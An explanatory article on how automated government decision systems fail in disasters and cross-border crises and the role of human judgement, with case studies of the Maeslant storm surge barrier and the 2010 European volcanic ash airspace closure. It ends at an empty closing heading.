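# Automated government systems in natural disasters and cross-border crises, and the role of human judgement

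## Automated decisions in government and how a shock breaks them

Governments use computers, formulas and models to make, or largely make, many of the decisions needed in a disaster. Programs close flood barriers, forecasts of drifting ash determine which aircraft may fly, formulas release disaster money, and software sorts benefit claims into those to pay at once and those to hold back. Most of these systems work well on ordinary days and on the bad days their designers planned for. A shock is an event that nobody designed, tuned or trained the system to handle. Engineers, psychologists and crisis management researchers have argued for more than forty years over whether people can then step in, and whether they do any better than the machine.

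An automated decision system is a rule, formula, model or learned program whose output settles, or largely settles, an official decision. Official definitions differ on borderline cases. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains to federal departments when the country's rules on such systems apply, counts a system if it assists or replaces human judgement, discretion or critical thought in a decision that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes software that only scores or summarises a claim before an officer signs it off, but not a program that turns away applicants under 18 because the regulations clearly set that age. A study of disasters needs to count such fixed rules as well, because a rule with no discretion in it can do a lot of harm when circumstances change and nobody can make an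 exception.

### Three kinds of system

The age check is a fixed rule. Someone decided in advance what should happen and wrote it down as conditions, which the computer applies to each case.

A model with a trigger works in two steps. First, the model turns measurements into an estimate. It may be physical (equations for how water, air or heat moves) or statistical (a pattern drawn from past records). Then, if the estimate reaches a preset value, called the trigger, the system starts an action such as a closure, a payment or an alert. For example, a council might send out gritting lorries whenever the forecast road temperature drops to freezing.

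Learned systems, which are what most people now mean by AI, get their rules from examples. Programmers might give a program thousands of old benefit claims, each marked honest or fraudulent, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups reasonably well. The office then holds back any new claim that scores above a cut-off. The programmers don't write down what a suspicious claim looks like, and often nobody can explain exactly why one claim scores higher than another.

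Real systems mix fixed rules, equations and learned models. The cut-off on the fraud score is a fixed rule, and the forecast behind a trigger may come from a learned model instead of equations. In every case, people exercised judgement earlier, when they drafted the rule, chose the equations or picked the examples, with a certain range of events in mind.

### Four ways a shock breaks them

A disaster can cut off a model's inputs, as when a flood carries off a river gauge or a power cut disables the sensors. If the model then stops, the failure is at least obvious. It is worse if the model continues with the last good reading or a default value, because its output still looks normal. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) described a related problem. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend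 until it is too late to control. She advised designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious.

A shock can also make an automated system give wrong answers while every sensor still works, because conditions no longer match the system's assumptions. Suppose a fraud model has learned from ordinary years that a claimant who changes address, bank and employer within a week is probably a criminal. After a hurricane, thousands of honest people do all three. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model processes differ from those used to build or train it. It can happen without a disaster. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies, points out that a flood model that performs well in one river basin may fail in another. Fixed rules have much the same problem, since a demand for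 proof of address is reasonable in ordinary times but not after people have lost their homes.

Almost every automated system passes unusual cases to people, and the number of staff depends on how many such cases arise in a normal week. A shock can therefore overwhelm the staff even if the software works as designed. Suppose a claims office receives 1,000 claims a day, of which the software settles 98% and passes 20 to staff who can handle 40. A shock then raises the number of claims to 20,000 a day. Because more of them are unusual, the software passes on 10%, or 2,000. Claims have risen twentyfold, but the work for staff has risen a hundredfold, and each day's claims bring them fifty days of work.

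Finally, the system itself can go down if it loses power, its network or the building that houses its computers. However good the model is, the work then depends on the fallback, meaning the prepared way of doing it when the automated system is wrong or unavailable. Such failures also spread through the same connections that make services fast and cheap on a normal day. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems are hard for their own operators to understand and that tight links between them let a small disturbance in one disrupt the next.

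These four problems usually occur together. A single earthquake can disable the sensors, invalidate the model, overwhelm the claims office with applications and knock out the network within the same hour.

### Misses and false alarms

Even a system that is working properly makes two types of error. A miss is a failure to act when action was needed, and a false alarm is an action that was not needed. For a given model, moving the trigger threshold reduces one type only by increasing the other.

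A hypothetical town evacuates its riverside streets whenever a model forecasts a river level at or above a set trigger. Over the years the river has flooded ten times. With the trigger at 3.5 metres, the town would have evacuated before seven of those floods and had six false alarms. At 3.0 metres, it would have evacuated before nine and had 18 false alarms. Which trigger is better depends on how much harm a missed flood and a false alarm each do. The table counts only these errors and assigns a false alarm in ordinary times a harm of 1.

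| Trigger | Misses | False alarms | Ordinary times (miss 5, false alarm 1) | Hospital by the river (miss 50, false alarm 1) | Icy roads (miss 5, false alarm 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 3 | 6 | 21 | 156 | 45 |
| 3.0 m | 1 | 18 | 23 | 68 | 95 |

Lowering the trigger removes two misses and adds twelve false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than six false alarms. In ordinary times a miss does five times the harm of a false alarm, so 3.5 metres is narrowly the right setting. If an earthquake forces the town to put a field hospital on the riverbank, a miss becomes ten times as harmful, and the old trigger is badly wrong. If the high water comes with an ice storm, driving people out at night may be about as dangerous as leaving them to a modest flood, and the lower trigger would be the wrong choice. The model is as accurate as before in both cases, but somebody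 set the trigger at 3.5 metres by weighing the harms in a quieter year, and those harms have since changed.

Distribution shift can have the same effect. If debris changes the river's course and the forecasts come out half a metre too low, a trigger of 3.0 metres behaves like one of 3.5, and the system misses more floods even though nobody decided to raise the trigger. A better model could reduce both misses and false alarms, but the town won't get one during a flood.

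### Where the people stand

Someone might notice the hospital and override the trigger, but whether they can depends first on their formal role. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval for each action. A human on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the system acts unless someone stops it. When humans are out of the loop, they have no routine part in the decision.

These labels describe a person's authority, not whether they have the time or knowledge to use it. An official in the loop who approves 400 recommendations a day may change less than an official on the loop who watches one barrier and knows the river. Another obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or to overlook what the machine does not report. For example, a duty officer might see water in the street but trust the green light on the screen, or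 never look out of the window because no alarm has rung. Bainbridge described something close to this tendency, without using the name, before psychologists studied it in experiments. She wrote that operators will not watch automatic equipment properly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

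### Bainbridge's irony

She argues more broadly that designers see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the process. But designers cannot work out how to automate everything, so the operator is left with the remaining tasks, typically handling abnormal conditions. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. In the control rooms Bainbridge described, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. They acquire this knowledge by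 acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator called to the controls by an alarm doesn't have that time, and something is probably already wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill and a lighter workload than average.

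Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies going back to 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can check those decisions as they happen, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

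The first generation of automated government systems may look safer than it is, because former manual operators supervise it and their successors will not have the same skills. The systems that work best, where people rarely need to intervene, may also need the most spending on training. It is hard to ask a finance ministry for that money when it bought the system to save on staff.

Bainbridge's examples come from process plants and flight decks, so applying them to government claims requires some care. An officer with a disputed claim usually has hours or days and can read the file before acting, so losing track of the current situation matters less than it does in a control room. The loss of practice probably matters just as much, because if software settles all the ordinary claims, new staff never learn what one looks like. The usual remedies may also cause problems. Hollnagel and Dekker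 (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, define irony as a solution that makes a problem worse, and they apply this criticism to training, procedures and design as well as automation. Bainbridge had already given an example when she observed that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

### The case for the machine

The designers she criticised still had a point. People are slow under stress and focus on what is in front of them. Two officers may decide the same case differently, and one officer may decide it differently at the end of a fourteen-hour shift. When a disaster hits, some are asleep or rescuing their own families. A formula gives the same answer at three in the morning as at noon, and officials can publish it beforehand so that everyone knows which payments or closures it will trigger. Many of these systems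 exist because people had failed at the task or could not do it in the time available.

Boin gives an example of how slow an organisation full of capable people can be. In 2004 the United States opened its Homeland Security Operations Center, with a huge budget and hundreds of specialists, to assemble an accurate picture of any crisis. When Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans the following year, information about the breaches got lost in the centre, and the federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that the city was under water. A few water gauges and an alarm might have alerted them within minutes, if the gauges had survived. Boin draws a different lesson, which the episode also supports. He doubts that new technology is the answer and thinks the cure is to teach information managers to find and interpret reports from many organisations.

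Bainbridge also thought some decisions should be left to machines. She held that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Pairing a person with a machine does not guarantee the strengths of both. She reported a 1980 study in which adding a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well.

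Whether a machine or a person should decide depends largely on how fast the emergency unfolds and whether the system's designers foresaw it. Machines are better suited to fast emergencies that were foreseen, and people to slow ones that were not. Fast, unforeseen emergencies are the hardest to handle. Bainbridge's solution is not to build the system at all, which is an option for someone planning a reactor but hardly for the government of a country on an earthquake fault.

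For the slower cases, people need what crisis researchers call adaptive capacity: the staff, skill, authority, information and time to act well when the plan no longer fits. Skill is not much use to a claims officer who lacks the authority to waive a pointless form. Boin summarises the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that societies do better by innovating and learning through trial and error than by trying to prevent every danger in advance. Boin replies that governments can use this view as an excuse. The people who remained in New Orleans were the poor, the elderly and the sick, who did not have the means to recover by their own ingenuity, so somebody has to pay for adaptive capacity before the shock.

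### When the crisis crosses a border

Cross-border crises damage authority more than any other part. The London School of Economics' *Introducing TransCrisis*, from a European research project in which the school took part, defines a crisis as a widely perceived threat that compels authorities to respond urgently under collective stress and deep uncertainty. A cross-border crisis (scholars say "transboundary") spans several countries or fields of policy, so no single authority can contain it. *Managing Transboundary Crises* (Ansell, Boin and Keller, 2010) uses pandemics, cyber attacks and prolonged failures of critical infrastructure as examples. It explores how crossing boundaries adds to the ordinary difficulties of crisis management, and what administrative machinery authorities would need to cope.

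Boin later described the difficulties in more detail. A cross-border crisis has no single site around which to organise a response. It may build up unnoticed for years and then escalate very quickly, and its causes often lie in a country or industry that responders do not know well. The same event can be a local matter in one country and a matter for the head of government in another. Officials normally deal with overlapping responsibilities by coordinating or centralising. Coordination takes time and requires everyone to know who the relevant parties are. Centralising requires governments to hand over powers, which they are reluctant to do, especially in an emergency.

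Countries can link their technical systems across a border without coordinating their political decisions. Europe's electricity grid operators have common network codes, bilateral agreements and joint crisis centres. But when Bulgaria interrupted its exchange of electricity with its neighbours during the winter crises of 2016 and 2017, there was no mechanism for coordinating the political decisions, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Transboundary crisis management in the European Union*. Differences in data and rules add to the problem. If the invented river marked a frontier, authorities on one bank might order an evacuation at 3.0 metres and those on the other at 3.5, using forecasts from two models with different gauges. Residents could then watch their neighbours leave while their own authorities told them to stay.

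This is also why automatic triggers appeal to governments that share a risk. They can agree on a trigger before a crisis and avoid arguing over who decides. NATO's Article 5, for example, commits the allies to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Boin counts it among the more innovative international arrangements because it centralises the response to a threat the members have defined beforehand. But if a different threat arises, somebody has to change the trigger or set it aside, and in a cross-border crisis there may be nobody with the authority to do so.

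## The Dutch storm surge barrier that closes by computer

The Maeslant barrier stands at the mouth of the New Waterway, the canal that connects Rotterdam with the North Sea. It has two floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, which rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can reach the port. When a computer forecasts that the water will rise past a preset level, it starts to close the gates, and nobody has to approve the order. About two million people live behind the barrier. It has been in service since 1997, and for much of that time Dutch engineers have disagreed about how often it would fail to close.

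### Why the builders left people out

The Dutch government chose a barrier because the alternative, raising dikes through the historic centres of Rotterdam and Dordrecht, would have taken decades. The barrier was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 closure requests. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, traces the automatic procedure to that limit. The contractor used the limit to choose the closing equipment, and made closure completely automatic to avoid failures caused by human error.

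Rijkswaterstaat, the infrastructure ministry's agency that runs the barrier, paid for Mooyaart's research, but the reason he gives comes from a 1989 document by the building consortium. The consortium had an interest in showing that its design met the target, but its argument is sound within limits. A duty officer who wrongly left the barrier open in only one storm out of 1,000 would have a remarkably good record, yet those errors alone would use up the whole allowance for failure, leaving none for faulty pumps or valves.

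The officer would also face pressure that a program would not, since closing the barrier stops traffic to one of the world's busiest ports. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a master's thesis on what the barrier's safety analysis omits, observes that ships and harbour authorities with money at stake can delay a closure. He bases this partly on test closures, and expects strict enforcement to keep such delays to about one real closure in 1,000.

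Automation was not the only route to reliability. The designers of the older Hollandsche IJssel barrier, completed in 1958, relied on gates that drop under their own weight without outside power, and on a second gate behind the first in case one jammed. (The second gate did not arrive until 1976.)

### From forecast to closed gates

A program called BOS, whose Dutch initials stand for decision and support system, decides when to close the barrier. It collects weather forecasts, water levels and reports on the state of the equipment. It orders a closure if it predicts a level of 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, above the Dutch reference level, which is roughly mean sea level. Engineers expect Rotterdam's dikes to fail at about 3.6 metres. The margin allows for forecast errors, wind that piles up water behind the barrier, and river water that keeps flowing towards the sea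 after the gates shut.

BOS then chooses when to close the barrier. If the Rhine carries less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the barrier can close once the sea reaches 2 metres. If the flow is higher, BOS times the closure for slack water, when the tidal current turns, so that the basin behind the barrier has room for the river's water.

A second program, BesW, moves the equipment. Each bank has its own copy, and the two exchange measurements. BesW floods the docks, opens their doors and sends commands to a third program, BesL, which controls the motor drive that pushes each gate into the channel. BesW then lets water into the gate's compartments until the gate sinks. The compartments have to fill evenly or the gate tilts, and it must rest on the sill so lightly that it can lift again quickly. Closure takes two and a half hours on average. In some storms the gates have to float up midway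 to let river water out and sink again.

The operators are on the loop and can command BesW through a manual interface. A separate water level panel can also send it commands to close or open. Operators can run individual devices from a motor control centre, but only if BesW permits it. Rijkswaterstaat has prepared procedures for repairing or working around particular faults during a closure. At the nearby Hartel sluice, which BOS also coordinates, staff still operate the controls themselves.

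The computer can still make mistakes, because it acts on a forecast. In one simulation, Mooyaart assumes a typical forecast error of 0.2 metres and a trigger of 3.1 metres, slightly above the official one. By his formula, the gates would be open about one time in six when the sea peaks at 3.3 metres, a level the dikes can withstand. At 3.6 metres, where the dikes are in danger, the chance falls to about six in 1,000. Waasdorp puts the chance of a critical error in the forecast or the weather data at between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The computer may therefore leave the barrier open by mistake at least as often as the imaginary duty officer. But the officer would have relied on the same forecast and added some errors of their own.

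### Checking the programs by proof

In formal verification, engineers describe a program in mathematical notation and use software to check whether a statement about it holds in every situation the description allows, whereas ordinary testing runs the program on only a selection of cases. One such statement for the barrier is that the step of opening a dock door finishes only when at least two switches register the door as open.

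Engineers used formal methods on BOS first. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes how they specified its behaviour in one formal language and its communications in another, and how programmers then wrote the code without a formal link to the specification. Some years later, Madlener and colleagues examined the component that determines whether the water level is too high. They translated its code into a form a theorem prover could handle, compared it with the specification and found some discrepancies. A discrepancy isn't necessarily dangerous, but a proof about the specification applies to the running program only if the two agree, and this component directly affects the decision to close the barrier.

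Beers and colleagues studied BesW, whose software Rijkswaterstaat wants to replace. The agency's authoritative description of the system included 15,000 lines of low-level code, and nobody had formally checked it. The team turned the description into a model of about 5,000 lines, with some 500 trillion possible states. They used the model to test 40 statements drawn from the description and from talks with experts on the barrier. Of these, 36 held as first written. Three more held after some rewording, including one that the experts had deliberately made false to see whether the method would catch it. The last was fundamentally wrong because it described a function from an earlier specification that the current design lacks.

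One reworded statement concerned the step in which the water in the dock reaches the level of the river. This step ends when the levels match or a timer runs out, but the experts had asked the team to confirm that it ends once at least two sluice gates in the dock door are open. Someone taking over halfway through a closure might need to know that the step can end with the levels still unequal.

The work also exposed a design flaw. When pumps fail, BesW can switch on more of the others than the electricity budget allows. Tests on healthy equipment would never reveal this fault because it appears only after pumps have failed.

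The computer checked each statement in less than forty minutes, so the method is practical. But to keep the model manageable, the team included only a few representative water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves. They also left out the messages that BesW sends to its operators, so the proofs cover how the machinery responds to commands, but not whether a person watching it could tell what was going on.

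### From one in 1,000 to one in ten

Even a program that follows its specification perfectly can't close a barrier if the pumps have broken down. Soon after the barrier opened, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat said it did not meet the one-in-1,000 target, and in 2000 the agency decided to redo the analysis. In 2003 NRG, a Dutch nuclear consultancy, estimated that the barrier would fail to close about one time in ten.

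The hundredfold difference came from the assumptions behind the two estimates, not from a matching decline in the barrier. Mooyaart explains that the designers had estimated a single failure probability for all the software together, whereas NRG estimated one for each software task. Even NRG's lowest figure for one task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. Although the automatic closure was designed to avoid human error, it still depended on how well people organised its operation. The designers had assumed that a first-rate safety organisation would run the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up.

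Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could improve the barrier but not reach the original target. A 2006 study found that a limit of one failure in 100 would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, so the agency adopted that limit. The limit is now a legal requirement, not an estimate of how the barrier performs, and the barrier's managers have struggled to meet it since it was adopted.

In the simplest of Mooyaart's models, the sea rises above the critical 3.6 metres about once in 100 years. If the barrier fails once in 100 requests, Rotterdam floods about once in 10,000 years. With NRG's figure of one failure in ten, it floods once in 1,000 years, and with the original target, once in 100,000. A closed barrier collapses only about once in a million years. Mooyaart estimates that overall, failures to close account for more than 70% of the city's flood frequency. He also calculates that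 a sea level rise of about 25 centimetres could justify a limit ten times stricter than today's.

### What repairs by staff are worth

To meet the looser limit, Rijkswaterstaat reorganised maintenance according to risk and made repairs during a closure a formal part of the procedure. It now relied on people to make those repairs, although it had accepted a design meant to work without them.

A calculation with invented figures shows why that made sense. Suppose a person deciding whether to close the barrier is wrong once in 1,000 times and the equipment fails once in 100. Suppose also that a computer never decides wrongly, an assumption that favours the computer, and that staff, if present, repair half of the equipment faults in time. The table gives the approximate number of failures in 10,000 closure requests.

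| Who decides | Repairs during closure | Wrong decisions | Unrepaired faults | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | None | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Computer | None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Person | Half of faults | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Computer | Half of faults | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Replacing the person with a computer prevents ten failures, while repairs prevent fifty. Staff would need to fix only one fault in ten to prevent as many failures as the computer does. Replacing the person would prevent more failures than repairs if the person decided wrongly more than about once in 200 times. The comparison also depends on how reliable the equipment is. The builders expected the barrier to fail less than once in 1,000 times from all causes, and on that assumption human error could have been the largest danger. It became a minor one once the equipment and software looked far less reliable. The Dutch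 combined the two measures, using a computer to make the decision and staff to make repairs.

Rijkswaterstaat makes a similar calculation in its own analysis, using more than 1,200 pages of fault trees (diagrams of how small failures can combine to keep the barrier from closing). The analysts first calculate the probability of a failed closure without staff repairs. They then lower the probability of each combination of failures for which staff have a suitable procedure. Waasdorp gives the figure before this reduction as 0.07. (He writes 0.7 in another passage, but 0.07 fits NRG's estimate much better.) To reach the legal limit of 0.01, staff would have to rescue about six of every seven closures that would otherwise fail.

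That is a lot to ask, and nobody has checked the assumed success rates against the operators' actual performance. The agency took its figures for human error from a nuclear industry handbook, which Waasdorp also applied to staff with different levels of training. He set the barrier's failure probability at 0.01 for staff with normal training. It fell to 0.004 with highly trained staff and rose to 0.09 with poorly trained ones. Because he chose the middle value himself, only the spread is informative, and he has no data from the barrier's crews to confirm it. But the gap between the best and worst training is 86 times as large as the one-in-1,000 decision error. Unless the handbook is wildly wrong, how well the repairers are trained matters more than who gives the order.

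Consultants suggested in 2006 that the barrier should start closing earlier, which would give staff more time to fix faults. Mooyaart lists better-trained staff and better test procedures among the improvements that look more promising than a second barrier behind the first.

### Storms the barrier has not met

Rijkswaterstaat's reliability experts said in 2022 that the analysis missed important ways the barrier could fail and was too poor to validate. According to Waasdorp, one person maintains the fault tree, so few colleagues can challenge its assumptions. Waasdorp listed 58 events that the analysis might have left out or treated wrongly, such as a pandemic that keeps staff at home, or experienced engineers retiring with knowledge that nobody wrote down. He made the list alone, without operational experience of the barrier, and dismissed most of the external hazards on it as too unlikely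 or already covered.

Four experts then proposed omitted events of their own and estimated how much each would raise the probability of failure. The average of their middle estimates was a 5% increase, which would raise the probability from 0.0100 to 0.0105. Waasdorp also combined all the events into a total probability above 0.3, but he warns against taking it literally. His method counts the original 0.01 again for every event, which accounts for most of the increase.

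Their concern about storms is harder to dismiss. The barrier has never closed in a storm as severe as the one it was designed for, and repairers would have to work in such a storm if a fault occurred. The analysis assumes that the weather does not affect the chance of a fault, but one expert thought that storm conditions could double the probability of failure.

Operators would also have little experience of storm closures. By Mooyaart's formula, the sea reaches the 3.0 metre trigger only about once in 16 years, so an operator could go through half a career knowing such closures mainly from tests. This is the loss of practice that Bainbridge described in control rooms, and test closures can only partly make up for it. Maintenance has a similar weakness. Waasdorp heard of a water pump that staff had serviced but not tested, and they did not discover that it was broken until they needed it.

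The experts disagreed about whether people are the weak point. When Waasdorp asked how much human decision-making added to the barrier's chance of failure, one of the four gave a negative range, reasoning that people's decisions can make a closure more likely to succeed.

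## The closure of European airspace for volcanic ash in 2010

In April 2010 ash from Eyjafjallajökull, an ice-capped volcano in Iceland, drifted across Europe, and most of the continent's airspace closed for several days. Officials in each country ordered their own closures, whereas a computer gives the order at the Maeslant barrier. But the officials were following a rule that aircraft must avoid all volcanic ash, and they relied on a computer model to predict where the ash would be. In effect, they closed airspace wherever the model showed possible ash.

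### A rule for clouds that aircraft could fly around

The rule exists because of two near-disasters, which Theresa Villiers, a British transport minister, described to MPs in a debate published by Parallel Parliament as *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010). In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into ash near Jakarta and all four engines stopped. It glided from 37,000 feet to 13,500 before the pilot could restart them. In 1989 a KLM 747 lost all four engines on its approach to Anchorage and dropped 14,000 feet.

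*Jet Engines and Volcanic Ash* (Clarkson, 2024) gives Rolls-Royce's account of how ash damages an engine. Ash wears down the compressor at the front of the engine, then melts in the hot section and sticks in the turbine behind it. Both effects bring the engine closer to a surge, in which the flow of air through the compressor breaks down.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international flying, had a contingency plan for Europe under which aircraft should avoid ash. In the 1990s it had also set up Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres (VAACs) to forecast where ash would go. The London centre, which covers Iceland, is part of the Met Office, Britain's weather service. *Validation of the UK Met Office (London VAAC) dispersion model (NAME)* (Hort, Devenish and colleagues, 2011) explains that the centre's standard forecast had only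 two values, hazard and no hazard.

This amounts to setting the trigger as low as possible, which is sensible as long as false alarms do little harm. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010) pointed out that aircraft could generally fly around the ash in earlier eruptions, so a false alarm usually meant only a detour. Eyjafjallajökull's ash was unusually fine, and the jet stream carried it over almost all of Europe, so aircraft could not fly around it. The trigger stayed the same even though a false alarm now did far more harm.

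The British government had been warned about Icelandic eruptions but dropped them from its assessment of major risks in 2009, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

### How the model works

A dispersion model is a program that predicts where the wind will carry ash, gas or radioactive material. The Met Office wrote its own, called NAME, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. *Operational prediction of ash concentrations in the distal volcanic cloud* (Webster, Thomson and colleagues, 2012) describes how NAME modelled the ash from the eruption. The program releases a large number of imaginary particles above the volcano, each representing a mass of ash. At every time step it moves each particle with the forecast wind and adds a small random push for turbulence too fine for the weather model to show. Heavier particles sink faster, and rain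 washes some out. The program calculates concentrations by adding up the mass in boxes about 40 kilometres square and up to 20,000 feet deep, averaged over six hours.

Before it can do any of this, the model needs a source term, meaning the amount, timing and height of the release. The wind forecast comes from a well-tested weather model, but nobody can weigh the ash leaving a volcano. (The same gap would trouble Japan's radiation forecasts a year later.) The Met Office worked backwards from the height of the plume, which the Icelandic weather service measured mainly with a radar at Keflavík airport. In the version of the calculation that Webster and colleagues used for their tests, the emission rate in kilograms per second is

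M = 140.8 × H^(1/0.241)

where H is the height of the plume above the vent in kilometres. The exponent is a little over four, so errors in height grow quickly: a plume 20% higher means twice as much ash. The radar was accurate to only one or two kilometres. If it put the plume at 6 kilometres, give or take one, the emission rate at the top of that range would be four times the rate at the bottom.

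The formula is a rough fit to past eruptions, and for about half of them its estimate differed from the true rate by more than a factor of three or four. Most of the ash falls to the ground near the volcano, and estimates of the share that travels far ranged from 0.05% to 10%. *Evaluating the structure and magnitude of the ash plume* (Dacre, 2011) later estimated this share at around 3% for the 2010 eruption.

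In the first days the Met Office fed the model a nominal amount of ash and did not try to forecast actual concentrations. It drew the edge of the cloud using an American table that gave a threshold for visible ash at each range of plume heights. The thresholds changed by factors of ten, so a small difference in the measured height could move the edge a long way.

### Why the zero limit mattered

The rule allowed no ash, but no forecast can show exactly where the ash ends, so the maps needed a cut-off. Webster and colleagues later worked out that the edge of the cloud on the early maps corresponded to roughly 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, so lower concentrations were in effect treated as zero.

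The model's estimates were typically off by a factor of four or five. Suppose it estimates 0.3 milligrams of ash per cubic metre over an airport, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.5. With a limit of 0.2, the airport closes, even though the true figure may well be below the limit. If the limit is 2, the airport can open because the whole range falls below it. The estimate is equally uncertain in both cases, but with the higher limit the uncertainty affects the decision only where the ash is much thicker.

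Something close to this happened on 14 May, when the volcano was still erupting and a research aircraft took four measurements near northern Britain. The measured peaks ranged from 0.07 to 0.92 milligrams. Webster and colleagues later reran the model with the plume heights available during the eruption, and its predictions for those four points were between 0.04 and 0.11. They then used corrected heights, which put the previous day's maximum a few hours earlier, and the predictions rose to between 1.0 and 1.7. Under the original rule, all four places would have stayed open based on the first run and closed based on the second. With a limit of 2 milligrams, they would have stayed open in both cases.

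The Met Office also deliberately leaned towards caution. It assumed that the ash was spread evenly from the vent to the top of the plume, which was probably wrong, because it wanted to avoid showing clear air where there might be ash. Forecasters adjusted the maps by hand when other evidence disagreed with the model. People were therefore involved at both the Met Office and the aviation authorities, but neither group could decide that a little ash was acceptable, because the rule had already settled that question.

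### Six days in April

Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that manages the flow of air traffic across Europe, counted the flights each day in its *Update on European air traffic situation* (2010). FlightGlobal reconstructed the order of the airspace closures.

| Date | Flights | Change from a week earlier | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 April | 28,087 | +0.6% | First warning of the plume |
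| Thu 15 April | 20,842 | −27% | Parts of Scandinavia, then Britain and Ireland |
| Fri 16 April | 11,659 | −59% | Frankfurt, northern France, countries as far east as Poland |
| Sat 17 April | 4,886 | −78% | Most of central and northern Europe |
| Sun 18 April | about 4,000 (expected) | −84% | As far south as northern Spain and northern Italy |

On Monday 19 April Eurocontrol and the national regulators agreed to shrink the no-fly area to the places with dense ash. Britain let commercial flights resume on the 20th.

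Eurocontrol's final count was more than 100,000 flights and 10 million passenger journeys disrupted between 15 and 22 April, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body. *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010), by the airlines' trade association IATA, puts airlines' lost revenue at $1.7 billion, and at about $400 million a day at the worst point. IATA had an interest in a high estimate because airlines were asking governments for help, but its figure left out hotel bills and charter flights. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated the cost to the world economy at about €5 billion, according to the Norwegian air research institute NILU (2012).

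Authority was split among several bodies, which makes cross-border crises hard to manage. The London centre forecast the ash but had no power to close airspace. Eurocontrol could hold back traffic, and it set up teleconferences within four hours of the first warning, but each country decided whether to close its own airspace. More than 20 national authorities did so, and some banned commercial flights outright. In Britain, the decision fell to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the safety regulator, and NATS, the air traffic control company.

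The European Commission said its first priority was to help reopen airspace under strict safety conditions (EUbusiness, 2010). EU transport ministers later agreed that such crises needed an international approach (European Parliament, *Volcanic ash crisis*, 2010). None of this helped much on 15 April. Each country could close its own airspace under a rule they already shared, but reopening it required a new rule, and nobody was responsible for writing one.

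### What changed the decision

Setting an ash limit above zero required knowing how much ash an engine could tolerate and how much was in the air. Neither figure was available when the closure began.

The first had to come from the engine makers, who had been advising airlines to avoid ash altogether. The CAA brought together the makers, airlines and regulators, who reviewed results from test flights on 17 and 18 April. The makers then agreed to raise the tolerance from zero to a very low level. According to Airport Technology, NATS manager Alex Bristol told reporters that the regulator had received scientifically backed evidence that went beyond one or two undamaged aircraft, and that the earlier criteria had been too cautious.

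Factors other than the evidence also had an influence. AIN (2010), an aviation news service, thought Britain had been taking the strictest approach in Europe and had come under intense commercial and political pressure. It also noted a forecast that the wind would soon push the ash north.

For the second number, the Met Office had to forecast the concentration of ash as well as its location. It compared the model with the first measurements from around 17 to 19 April and found that two corrections cancelled out. The model's concentrations needed dividing by 20, because only a small share of the ash, say 5%, stays in the air after the fall-out near the volcano. But ash travels in thin, patchy layers, so the peaks that might damage an engine could be about 20 times the average across one of the model's large grid boxes. The forecasters therefore used the model's raw figures as their estimate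 of the peaks, and checked them as more measurements came in.

The new British guidance allowed flights in up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, with extra inspections and maintenance. On 17 May the CAA added a band from 2 to 4 milligrams, in which an airline could fly for a limited time if the makers of its aircraft and engines agreed to the safety case. Villiers told MPs that the limit had risen by a factor of 20 since the start of the crisis, according to Parallel Parliament. This matches the increase from 0.2 milligrams, the level treated as zero in practice, to 4.

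The forecasts were less precise than these bands suggest. Webster and colleagues found that predicted peak concentrations were generally within a factor of about 30 of the measured ones, but only about a quarter were within a factor of two, the width of the band between 2 and 4 milligrams. Agreement improved considerably when they allowed for small errors in the cloud's position, so the model predicted the general area of the ash reasonably well but was poor at predicting concentrations at particular points. The regulators discussed these errors when they chose the bands, but an aircraft in a zone marked as 1 milligram could still meet more than 4.

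### Too cautious, or right to wait?

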